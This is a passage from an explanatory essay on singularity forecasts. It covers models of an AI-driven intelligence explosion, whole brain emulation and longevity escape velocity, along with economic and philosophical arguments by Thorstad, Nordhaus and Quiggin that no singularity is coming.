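Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines become faster without becoming more intelligent. Suppose doubling the speed of computers takes two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The designers think twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument of this kind in 1985.

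This example assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. The modern model of an intelligence explosion lets later improvements take more work, as in the equation for technology as a whole. Let A now be the level of AI software and R the amount of research effort, and suppose that

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{cR^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. (It has nothing to do with the β in the population curve.)

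While people do the research, if R grows at a steady rate n, software again grows steadily, at a rate of (λ/β)n. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, r, is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past progress, before machines take over the research.

Once AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, because better software provides more or better researchers. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β). After each doubling of software, the growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times what it was, so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Substituting r gives

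$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = 2^{\lambda(1/r - 1)}$$

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

With λ = 1 and r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before. The whole infinite series takes 1/(1 − 0.79), which is just under five times the length of the first doubling. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and the total has no limit. Here are both cases with a first doubling of three months:

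| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Second | 2.4 months | 4.0 months |
| Third | 1.9 months | 5.4 months |
| Fifth | 1.2 months | 9.8 months |
| Tenth | 0.4 months | 43 months |
| All ten | 13 months | 13 years |

The speed explosion is the special case in which β is 0 and λ is 1.

In the model, whether Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds depends on the value of r. Someone who thinks r is 0.7 can accept that machines will do all AI research, and do it very well, and still expect progress to slow down.

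### What the simple model leaves out

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that returns to software research might be high enough for an intelligence explosion without any new computer chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then estimated its speed and size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start from the moment when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their median estimate of r, the returns to software research, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

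They count software as having doubled when it improves enough to help research as much as running twice as many copies on the same computers would. So R is proportional to A by definition. How much research each doubling takes remains an open question, and converting improvements in quality into an equivalent number of copies involves a lot of guesswork.

The simple model leaves out computing power. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and a company with 900 times as much research labour still has the same computers. Davidson and Houlden account for this by giving labour and computing power equal weight, so a hundredfold increase in labour alone raises research effort only tenfold. After also allowing for duplicated work, they replace λ in the formula for doubling times with a median of 0.3, which makes any acceleration much more gradual. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes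 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.79, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling instead of five.

Their equation still lets extra labour make up for missing computing power without limit. If useful experiments need a minimum amount of computing power, adding researchers eventually stops helping. Defenders of the model reply that better researchers would waste less computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, running smaller ones and making fewer mistakes. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of their computing power they would progress only 40% more slowly. In another survey, five researchers estimated that full automation would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times. These are guesses about conditions none of the researchers has worked in, and five people are a very small sample.

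Davidson and Houlden also point out that the most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Companies have bought more computers, but their models have grown too, so they can't run more of these experiments than before. Recent progress therefore did not depend on running a growing number of them.

Another objection is that some tasks may resist automation. Davidson and Houlden mostly set it aside by assuming that AI does all the research and that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risks. Their forecast applies only under these assumptions, so progress at a company that kept people in charge of important decisions would not test the forecast.

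Software cannot keep doubling every week if each new model takes months to train. But developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. When Davidson and Houlden add both effects to their forecasting model, the estimated chance of at least three years' progress within one year hardly changes.

Finally, software cannot improve forever. No program will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top scientist. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that hyperbolic growth in natural systems usually levels off into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. They consider it unknown where this would happen for AI research.

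Davidson and Houlden put the limit 6 to 16 factors of ten above the software that first automates AI research. They assume that training this first system takes about 10,000 times the computation a human brain uses in thirty years of learning. The brain is probably far from the best possible learner, because a human expert spends only part of the day on relevant study, often with poor materials, and evolution does not always find good designs. In giraffes, for example, one nerve runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it started. Each step is plausible, but several of the factors are little more than guesses, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. In their model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

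With the median values, the model shows that the initial jump in speed from automation matters more than the acceleration that follows. Before automation, software doubles every three months. Automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11 days. Progress then speeds up for eight doublings, the shortest of which takes 14% less time than the first, before slowing down. Software doubles about 25 times in the first year, compared with 32 times if progress had stayed at eight times its old pace.

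With these numbers, most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. The feedback loop mainly keeps the new pace from fading too soon. An r well above 1 or a more distant limit would change this.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently accounted for half of all AI progress, so 25 doublings amount to about three years of overall progress at the old rate. Across all their simulations, they give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress will. It took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to ChatGPT. They also give about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. The model's assumption that companies stop adding computers may make these estimates too low.

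### What would be visible beforehand

An intelligence explosion could be close even while AI progress still looks fairly normal. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a research project instantly, and people do the other 10% at their usual pace. A project that used to take ten weeks now takes one. Research labour cannot become more than ten times as productive until AI takes over some of the remaining 10%, however good it becomes at its own share.

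If AI does a share f of the work, the most it can multiply research labour by is 1/(1 − f). Combining this with Davidson and Houlden's medians gives a rough idea of the effect on progress, again with no new computers for experiments:

| Share of research work automated | Research labour multiplied by at most | Pace of software progress | Pace of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
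| 90% | 10 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 99% | 100 | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 8 times | 4.5 times |

The last column assumes that the half of progress due to computing power continues at its old pace. AI could do half of all research work and still speed up overall progress by only about 12%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

The feedback loop is also weak until AI does nearly all of the work. If AI does 90% of a project 100 times as fast as people, doubling its speed shortens the project by only about 4%, because people's work takes up almost all of the remaining time. Once AI does the last 10% too, doubling its speed halves the labour time.

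The change need not be completely sudden. Davidson and Houlden point out that if full automation would make software progress 30 times as fast, earlier systems might already have made it 10 times as fast. Those systems would also have found the easier improvements, leaving fewer to find during the explosion itself. In a second version of their model, the effect of AI starts at an extra 10% and grows gradually, but the overall results are similar.

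The best early signs are therefore inside AI companies. One is the share of research that AI completes without help, especially work that people still do themselves, such as choosing which experiments to run. Another is shorter doubling times for software at companies that have not hired many more researchers or bought many more computers. Faster progress on its own is weaker evidence, because a company can also speed up by spending more. Researchers can also estimate r from their own past work, so a well-supported value far below 1 would count against an explosion even before AI had taken over any of the research.

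The theory gives no reason to expect a surge in world output at this stage, because the loop runs through software research, which employs very few people. It could speed up long before farms and factories changed much.

Vinge suggested two broader symptoms, that machines would take over more and more skilled jobs and that new ideas would spread faster. Both would also be likely if AI were an important but ordinary technology, so they do little to support his forecast over its rivals. He thought the event that set off the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might believe they were just adjusting some settings.

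He also described what people might see if no singularity was coming. Machines would fail to take over hardware design, and the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. He returned to the question in a 2007 talk. A similar test now applies to software. By the figures in the table, a company whose AI did 99% of its research should see software improve about four times as fast as before. If it still improved at the old rate, that would be strong evidence that something other than the supply of researchers was limiting progress.

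## Forecasts of posthuman life without an intelligence explosion

Humans could become posthuman even if machines never improve themselves explosively. Medicine might halt ageing, for example, or neuroscientists might copy human minds onto computers. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom argues more generally that human life is unlikely to stay roughly as it is over a long enough period.

### Four long-run outcomes

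Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. In extinction, people die out and nothing replaces them. In recurrent collapse, civilization keeps falling apart and the survivors keep rebuilding it. In a plateau, technology stops advancing while life is still recognizably human. The last is posthumanity, a condition with at least one of these features:

- a population above one trillion
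- a life expectancy above 500 years
- cognitive capacities, in a large share of people, more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum
- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time
- psychological suffering so reduced that it is rare
- any other change as large or profound as one of these

These criteria describe a whole society, while Bostrom's other definition, based on healthspan, cognition and emotion, describes a single being. A trillion people with ordinary bodies and minds would meet the first criterion, though none of them would individually be posthuman. Bostrom admits that the list is vague and somewhat arbitrary.

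He thinks recurrent collapse and a plateau are both hard to sustain. Endless collapse would require a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization, yet never strong enough to kill everyone. A plateau would require something to stop technological progress for good. The laws of physics don't seem to forbid a posthuman condition, and a long series of difficult but feasible steps would only delay it. People could refuse to develop technology further, but the refusal would have to be worldwide and last for tens of thousands of years. The surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might itself make society posthuman.

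This relies on his Technological Completion Conjecture, which could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, or people might continue doing research and simply never develop it. Even if the conjecture is true, people might not use the capabilities they develop.

### An outcome without a date

The argument strongly supports the conclusion that humanity will eventually leave the human condition, but it gives little indication of when. If the chance of leaving that condition is 5% per century, the chance of still being in it after 5,000 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the chance is 1% per century, reaching the same 8% takes about 25,000 years.

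The conclusion depends on the chance not shrinking too fast. If it starts at 5% and halves every century, there is about a 90% chance that people never leave the human condition. Bostrom allows that something like this could happen if a very stable political system with powerful surveillance chose to keep everything as it is.

Leaving the human condition also includes dying out. If the chance per century is 4% for extinction and 1% for posthumanity, posthumanity comes first in only one case in five. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century. (He also notes that people who think the risks are severe are more likely to write books about them.)

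No missed date could refute a claim of this kind. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they doubt that the technologies are possible or only that they are near, and whether they would still say "never" about the next 10,000 years. These are fair questions, but almost nothing that people now alive could observe would refute a claim about so long a period. A proof that no computer can reproduce what a brain does would rule out only one route to posthuman life, and refuting the claim would require ruling out every route.

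For the same reason, events can do little to support it. Someone who expects posthumanity in 10,000 years and someone who expects a permanent plateau slightly above today's level would make much the same predictions about the next fifty years, so the likelihood ratio will be close to 1 whatever happens in that time. To be testable, the forecast would have to include a particular technology and a date.

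### How to emulate a brain

Whole brain emulation, often called uploading, means building a software model of a particular brain that works the way that brain does. A model that only reproduces outward behaviour is a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model would probably make something up if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

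The plan that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up after a workshop in Oxford has three stages:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them, usually with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the images must show details of about 5 nanometres.
2. Reconstruction. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and estimates how each one behaves.
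3. Simulation. A computer calculates how the state of every neuron changes from moment to moment, and connects the result to a simulated body and surroundings.

Brain emulation requires researchers to know how much detail they can leave out, but not how the brain produces thought. An emulator of an old computer can copy its bits and ignore its electric currents, because the logic does not depend on small differences in current. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, tiny movements affect large ones, so a simulation cannot safely leave out any detail. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain resembles the computer in this respect, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if it does not. Evidence that the brain is not like the computer in this way would therefore refute their forecast, whereas Bostrom's general argument offers no comparable test.

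They then estimated when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human brain in real time:

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Earliest year on the supercomputer trend | Earliest year on the ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
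| Concentrations of proteins | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Most people at the workshop expected one of the first three levels to be enough, which still leaves a range from 2019 to 2087. These dates account only for processing power. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the second level is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals ten or twenty years earlier.

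### What the worm, the fly and the mouse show

Brain mapping has advanced a long way since 2008. Researchers now have complete connectomes, or wiring diagrams, of adult fruit fly brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is 0.2% of the brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of the mapped neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain.

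The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae, helped by faster microscopes and AI that traces neurons through the images. At $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Another 165-fold fall would reduce that to about $50 billion. The real cost would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are large and have complicated shapes that are harder to check.

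Recording what neurons do is harder. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously while distinguishing each one. Researchers have reached about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae, half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and roughly 1% in mice. They can't keep a living brain under a microscope for years, as they can a preserved one, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future.

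The worm C. elegans has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to at least trying to emulate an invertebrate. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a model that can crawl, and a newer model, BAAIWorm, reproduces a realistic zigzag movement. No model yet reproduces all of the worm's behavior, which includes learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

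One reason is that the wiring does not fully determine the activity. A team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. This is evidence against the least computationally demanding type of emulation in the table, which leaves out most of this chemistry. It is weaker evidence against more detailed emulations.

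Results from the fly are more encouraging, since models based on its connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. The limited success with the worm over forty years is also partly due to how few people have worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Still, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning, and seventeen years later the more basic shortage is data on how neurons behave.

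### A median that may not exist

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) uses the roadmap to estimate when brain emulation will arrive. It simulates 100,000 futures, each with randomly drawn values for the level of detail required, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future price of computing, and the time needed for scanning and neuroscience. In the model, emulation arrives when computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. The median arrival date is 2064. Half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% come before 2040.

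But these figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never become powerful enough for emulation. With those included, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the median moves to the early 2070s. When Sandberg used an older set of data on computer prices, the median among runs that reached emulation moved earlier, to 2059, but 51% of the runs never reached it, so that version has no overall median. Quoting only the two dates would make the older data look more favorable to emulation.

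Every run also assumes that researchers can eventually work out how to turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg could not put a probability on that, and he called the inputs largely his own guesses. *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2013) was also fairly optimistic, and judged the most likely of its four scenarios to be one in which emulation succeeds. One of its two greatest uncertainties was whether tiny probes could collect enough data inside living brains. Recordings made since then suggest this concern was justified.

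How much warning people would get before human brain emulation depends on which required technology arrives last. In 56% of Sandberg's runs, computing power arrives last, so people would probably see working emulations of smaller animals first. In 35%, neuroscience arrives last, so success could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure. By then, computers might be cheap enough to run huge numbers of emulations at once.

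Mind emulation can begin without an intelligence explosion, but it may soon lead to one. Bostrom points out that copying an emulated mind would take minutes or hours, and that each copy would start with all the skills of the original. A thousand copies of a good computer scientist could then work on making emulations faster.

Scanning a brain, however accurately, will not settle whether the person survives as the emulation, a question Sandberg and Bostrom set aside. A forecast that people will survive as emulations needs more assumptions than a forecast that computers will run minds like ours.

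### Longevity escape velocity

People might instead keep their bodies and stop them from ageing. Bostrom notes that a person who always had the death rate of a 20-year-old could expect to live about 1,000 years. If the annual risk of dying stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so 0.1% a year gives 1,000 years. In reality, an adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years.

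Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. The biomedical gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who has championed the idea since 2004, wants to repair the damage that builds up in the body with age, for example by replacing lost cells and clearing out waste. The first treatments would only have to keep patients alive until better ones were ready. In 2021 de Grey gave a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036. Kurzweil expects it in the early 2030s.

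Given the doubling time, medicine would have to halve the death rate at every age every eight years, or cut it by about 8% a year, to keep a person's risk of death constant as they grow older. At a more familiar 2% a year, halving takes 35 years. If everyone had the treatments, escape velocity would raise life expectancy at birth by roughly ten years per decade.

In *Nature Aging* in 2024, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They found that gains in life expectancy had generally slowed since 1990, and concluded that survival to age 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men. They considered radical life extension, defined as a gain of three years of life expectancy per decade, implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow biological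 ageing.

Other researchers have been more optimistic about the trend. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840, repeatedly passing supposed limits. Gains in life expectancy can also slow even if medical progress doesn't, because the same progress adds fewer years once few people die young. Saving a baby adds about eighty years of life, compared with perhaps six for an 85-year-old.

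A stronger answer from de Grey's supporters is that nobody was receiving the treatments he has in mind between 1990 and 2019. Both he and Olshansky would have expected slow gains in those years, so the figures can't show which of them is right. (The biologist Steven Austad, who also expects such treatments, bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150. The bet runs until 2150.) The study does rule out the weaker argument that escape velocity only requires current trends to continue. Death rates would have to start falling several times faster than they do now.

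Longevity escape velocity would take time to confirm even if it were achieved. If it arrived in 2032 and most people had the treatments, 78-year-olds in 2040 should be no more likely to die that year than 70-year-olds were in 2032.

### How much each route needs from AI

Kurzweil's date for escape velocity depends heavily on AI, because he expects AI to find new drugs and test them in simulated biology. If his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 fails, this one is likely to fail too. De Grey's programme grew out of laboratory biology and does not need human-level AI. Nor do attempts to improve the brain biologically, the last of Vinge's four routes. Better AI would probably help both.

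Brain emulation already relies on AI to trace neurons and to compress the scans, which would fill more than two billion terabytes for a single human brain. These specialized tools don't have to reason like a person. But Sandberg and Bostrom recognized that AGI might arrive before emulation. If it did, and could do neuroscience, emulation might follow much sooner than Sandberg expected, because his model doesn't account for that help.

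## The case that no singularity is coming

Someone can expect machines as intelligent as people and still expect no singularity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes that this would lead to a sustained period of accelerating growth that leaves machines many times more intelligent than the people who designed them.

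### How long the growth has to last

Thorstad first argues that those who forecast an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, or twenty if it doubled every two years. Forecasts of an explosion usually need even faster growth. In Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad gives claims like this a low starting probability, so a few suggestive considerations cannot make them likely. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence 99 times as probable with an explosion as without one to reach even odds.

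In the discussion under *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, one reader objected that economic growth has been hyperbolic for most of history, as Roodman found, so continued hyperbolic growth would not be extraordinary. This objection depends on Roodman's curve, which world output has not followed for several decades.

Another reader asked why the growth has to last so long. Once machines are clearly smarter than people, people may no longer control their own future, and a few days of explosive growth might be enough to reach that point. A reply defending the paper compared a short burst to the growth of world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The comparison is weak, because the larger population still consisted of people. If Thorstad is right about growth, there will be no intelligence explosion of the kind he describes, but a singularity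 in Vinge's sense could still happen, because it only requires minds smarter than ours.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest are harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the research problems themselves, so giving them to AI researchers would not remove it.

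The best-known measurements come from the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year. For the US economy as a whole it fell by about 5% a year, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

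The chip figures count in favor of an intelligence explosion, despite first appearances. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That puts r, the returns to research, at about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If research effort had been able to grow as fast as the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated even though each doubling was harder than the last. For the whole economy, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about one third, which is too low for acceleration.

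So falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion if research effort can grow faster than the difficulty. The reader who cited Roodman made the same reply to Thorstad. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since tried to estimate whether this condition holds for AI itself. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Ruling out acceleration would require a well-supported estimate of r below 1.

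Bloom and colleagues studied chips, crops, medicines and individual firms, and generally found that it took more and more researchers to sustain a constant exponential rate of improvement. A clear counterexample would be an important technology that kept up such a rate for decades with a constant number of researchers.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad next argues that one obstacle is enough to slow the whole process. The parts of an algorithm that nobody can speed up limit how fast the whole algorithm runs, just as the 10% of the work that humans still do limits the speed of a research project that AI has otherwise automated. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody could make them all thousands of times more efficient overnight. Anyone who expects fast and sustained self-improvement has to assume that AI will overcome every major bottleneck.

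The explosion Davidson and Houlden forecast would run on existing chips, so it would not have to wait for mines and factories, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. Believers can add that a tenfold speed-up before the first serious bottleneck would already be dramatic, and that companies have a strong incentive to automate any single task that is holding up everything else. Most bottlenecks therefore delay an explosion or make it smaller. A bottleneck would prevent one altogether only if people and machines together could not remove it.

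Physical limits are harder to remove. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Fitting more transistors into the same area takes more energy, which overheats the chip. A new chip factory also costs billions of dollars. Any other way of improving AI will eventually reach its own limits.

Kurzweil's supporters replied to this long ago. In the comments on *Singularity draft review*, a 2005 post by the Australian economist John Quiggin, one reader objected that if growth has a limit, everyone is just guessing where it is. Tyler Emerson answered with the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10^50 operations per second. That equals 10^31 brains by Kurzweil's most conservative estimate of 10^19 operations per second for each brain. The first reader called this highly speculative,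 but a much better argument than extending a hundred-year trend.

Lloyd's figure shows that the laws of physics allow machines far beyond human ability, but not that anyone can build them. Heat and cost may stop chipmakers many orders of magnitude short of that figure. The argument from physical limits rules out infinite growth, which hardly anyone predicts, but leaves open whether the ceiling is slightly or enormously above human ability.

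### What more hardware buys

A chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he finds implausible. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

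Thorstad's case depends on this argument more than on any other, as his criticism of Bostrom shows. In Bostrom's model, the speed of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of adding each unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that the difficulty per unit fell as fast as capacity rose. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because research on chips grew 18-fold. But the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over the same years, so the effort needed to add each transistor still fell sharply. Correcting Bostrom's figure would therefore slow the explosion in his model but not prevent it, unless intelligence rises much more slowly than the number of transistors.

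Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the units. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point advantage multiplies the odds of winning by about three. A program that gains 200 points every few years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against the same opponent. Neither number measures how much AI research the program could do, which is what matters for a feedback loop.

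Thorstad invited believers in a singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that consistently grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so. METR, a group that tests AI systems, offered a candidate in 2025. It estimated how long skilled people need for the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and found that this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This partly meets the challenge, but spending on AI also grew exponentially in those years, and doing longer tasks is not the same as designing better AI.

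He also wants believers to show that Chalmers's proportionality thesis would hold over many generations of machines. Comparing Turing with an average person cannot show that, because Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He argued that a singularity depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour and ordinary machines. If it replaces them easily, firms buy more of it as it gets cheaper, and the whole economy begins to grow as fast as computing. If it doesn't, growth depends on the work that computing cannot speed up, such as cutting hair.

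As *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary of the paper, describes it, Nordhaus used six tests:

| Measure | Expected near a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rising slowly |
| Price of capital goods | Falls rapidly | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rises rapidly | Falling slightly |
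| Information's share of capital | Approaches 100% | Rising slowly |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

The test for wages makes sense even though workers' share of income should shrink to almost nothing, because 5% of an economy a hundred times larger is about eight times as much as 60% of today's.

Only two of Nordhaus's tests, capital's share of income and information's share of capital, showed change in the direction a singularity would require. Both shares were changing so slowly that a singularity would not arrive before 2100, though his model shows how one could still happen.

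Some of the measures have since moved towards a singularity. US labour productivity grew by more than 2% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Labour's share of output in US business fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Companies have also spent heavily on data centres, which should raise information's share of capital. But none of this comes close to passing the tests. Productivity grew faster during the internet boom around 2000, and a labour share of 54% is still far from zero.

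Believers can accept all of Nordhaus's results and still expect an intelligence explosion soon, because it would begin inside a few companies before showing up in national statistics. His projections also assume that information will keep replacing labour about as easily as it has in the past. AI that could do a whole job, instead of helping someone do it, would change that. By Nordhaus's tests, sceptics should change their minds about the economy if productivity and wage growth speed up together while capital's share of income rises rapidly.

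### Quiggin's knife-edge

Quiggin (2026) took up a similar question from the demand side in *The Singularity has been postponed*. He reposted his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near* because he thought it already contained the analysis needed for the current debate about AI and growth. The 2026 post's subtitle, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is a joke about predicted events that never get any closer.

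One reader in Australia was unimpressed by most of Kurzweil's evidence. He thought technological change had become very slow outside computing and communications. His copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive by post, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. Freddie deBoer makes a related argument in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*. American infant mortality fell from about 100 per 1,000 births in 1900 to about 20 in 1970, and is now slightly below 6, so most of the improvement came before the digital age. Both arguments are evidence against the claim that technology in general keeps accelerating, but they are weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, which would be a new process.

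Quiggin did take Moore's law seriously. He had first set out his argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a 2005 post by John Q. If computing power doubles every two years, it gets about a thousand times cheaper in twenty. What this does to the economy depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If P is the price and ε the elasticity, the amount people buy is proportional to P^(−ε), and the amount they spend is proportional to P^(1−ε). After ten halvings of the price:

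| Elasticity | Computing bought | Spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | One thirty-second |
| 0.9 | 512 times | Half |
| 1.0 | 1,024 times | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | Double |
| 1.5 | 32,768 times | 32 times as much |

If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free and adds less and less to growth, while the rest of the economy continues as before. If it is above 1, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, and overall growth speeds up towards the pace of Moore's law. Quiggin estimated that technical progress in digital communications had jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. He wrote that a few years of such growth across the whole economy might not be Kurzweil's singularity, but would make most economic calculations irrelevant. Ordinary growth of about 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which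 he called a knife-edge.

An elasticity slightly above or below 1 makes only a gradual difference. At 0.9 or 1.1, spending changes only by a factor of two in twenty years. Quiggin also suggested that the elasticity might stay near 1, because many problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement takes exponentially more computing. Thorstad makes essentially the same argument about hardware. Quiggin's own estimate in 2005 was slightly above 1, and he did not rule out very rapid growth.

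In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) applied the argument to the AI boom. If superintelligent agents are built, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged. People would still benefit greatly, but investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. In late November 2026, he found the second scenario "a bit more plausible", citing a chart in which spending on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, seemed to have levelled off, though he said nobody could tell for sure.

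If token prices are still falling, flat spending means an elasticity of about 1, so customers are buying many more tokens without paying more in total. That is bad for investors and could slow AI progress by reducing the money for new computers. But elasticity can change with what computers can do, and companies could spend the money that now goes to wages on a system that could replace an employee. A collapse in AI investment would therefore delay a singularity without showing that one was impossible. Quiggin would change his mind only if demand grew fast enough to make computing a steadily larger part of the economy.

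### Fast inventions and slow adoption

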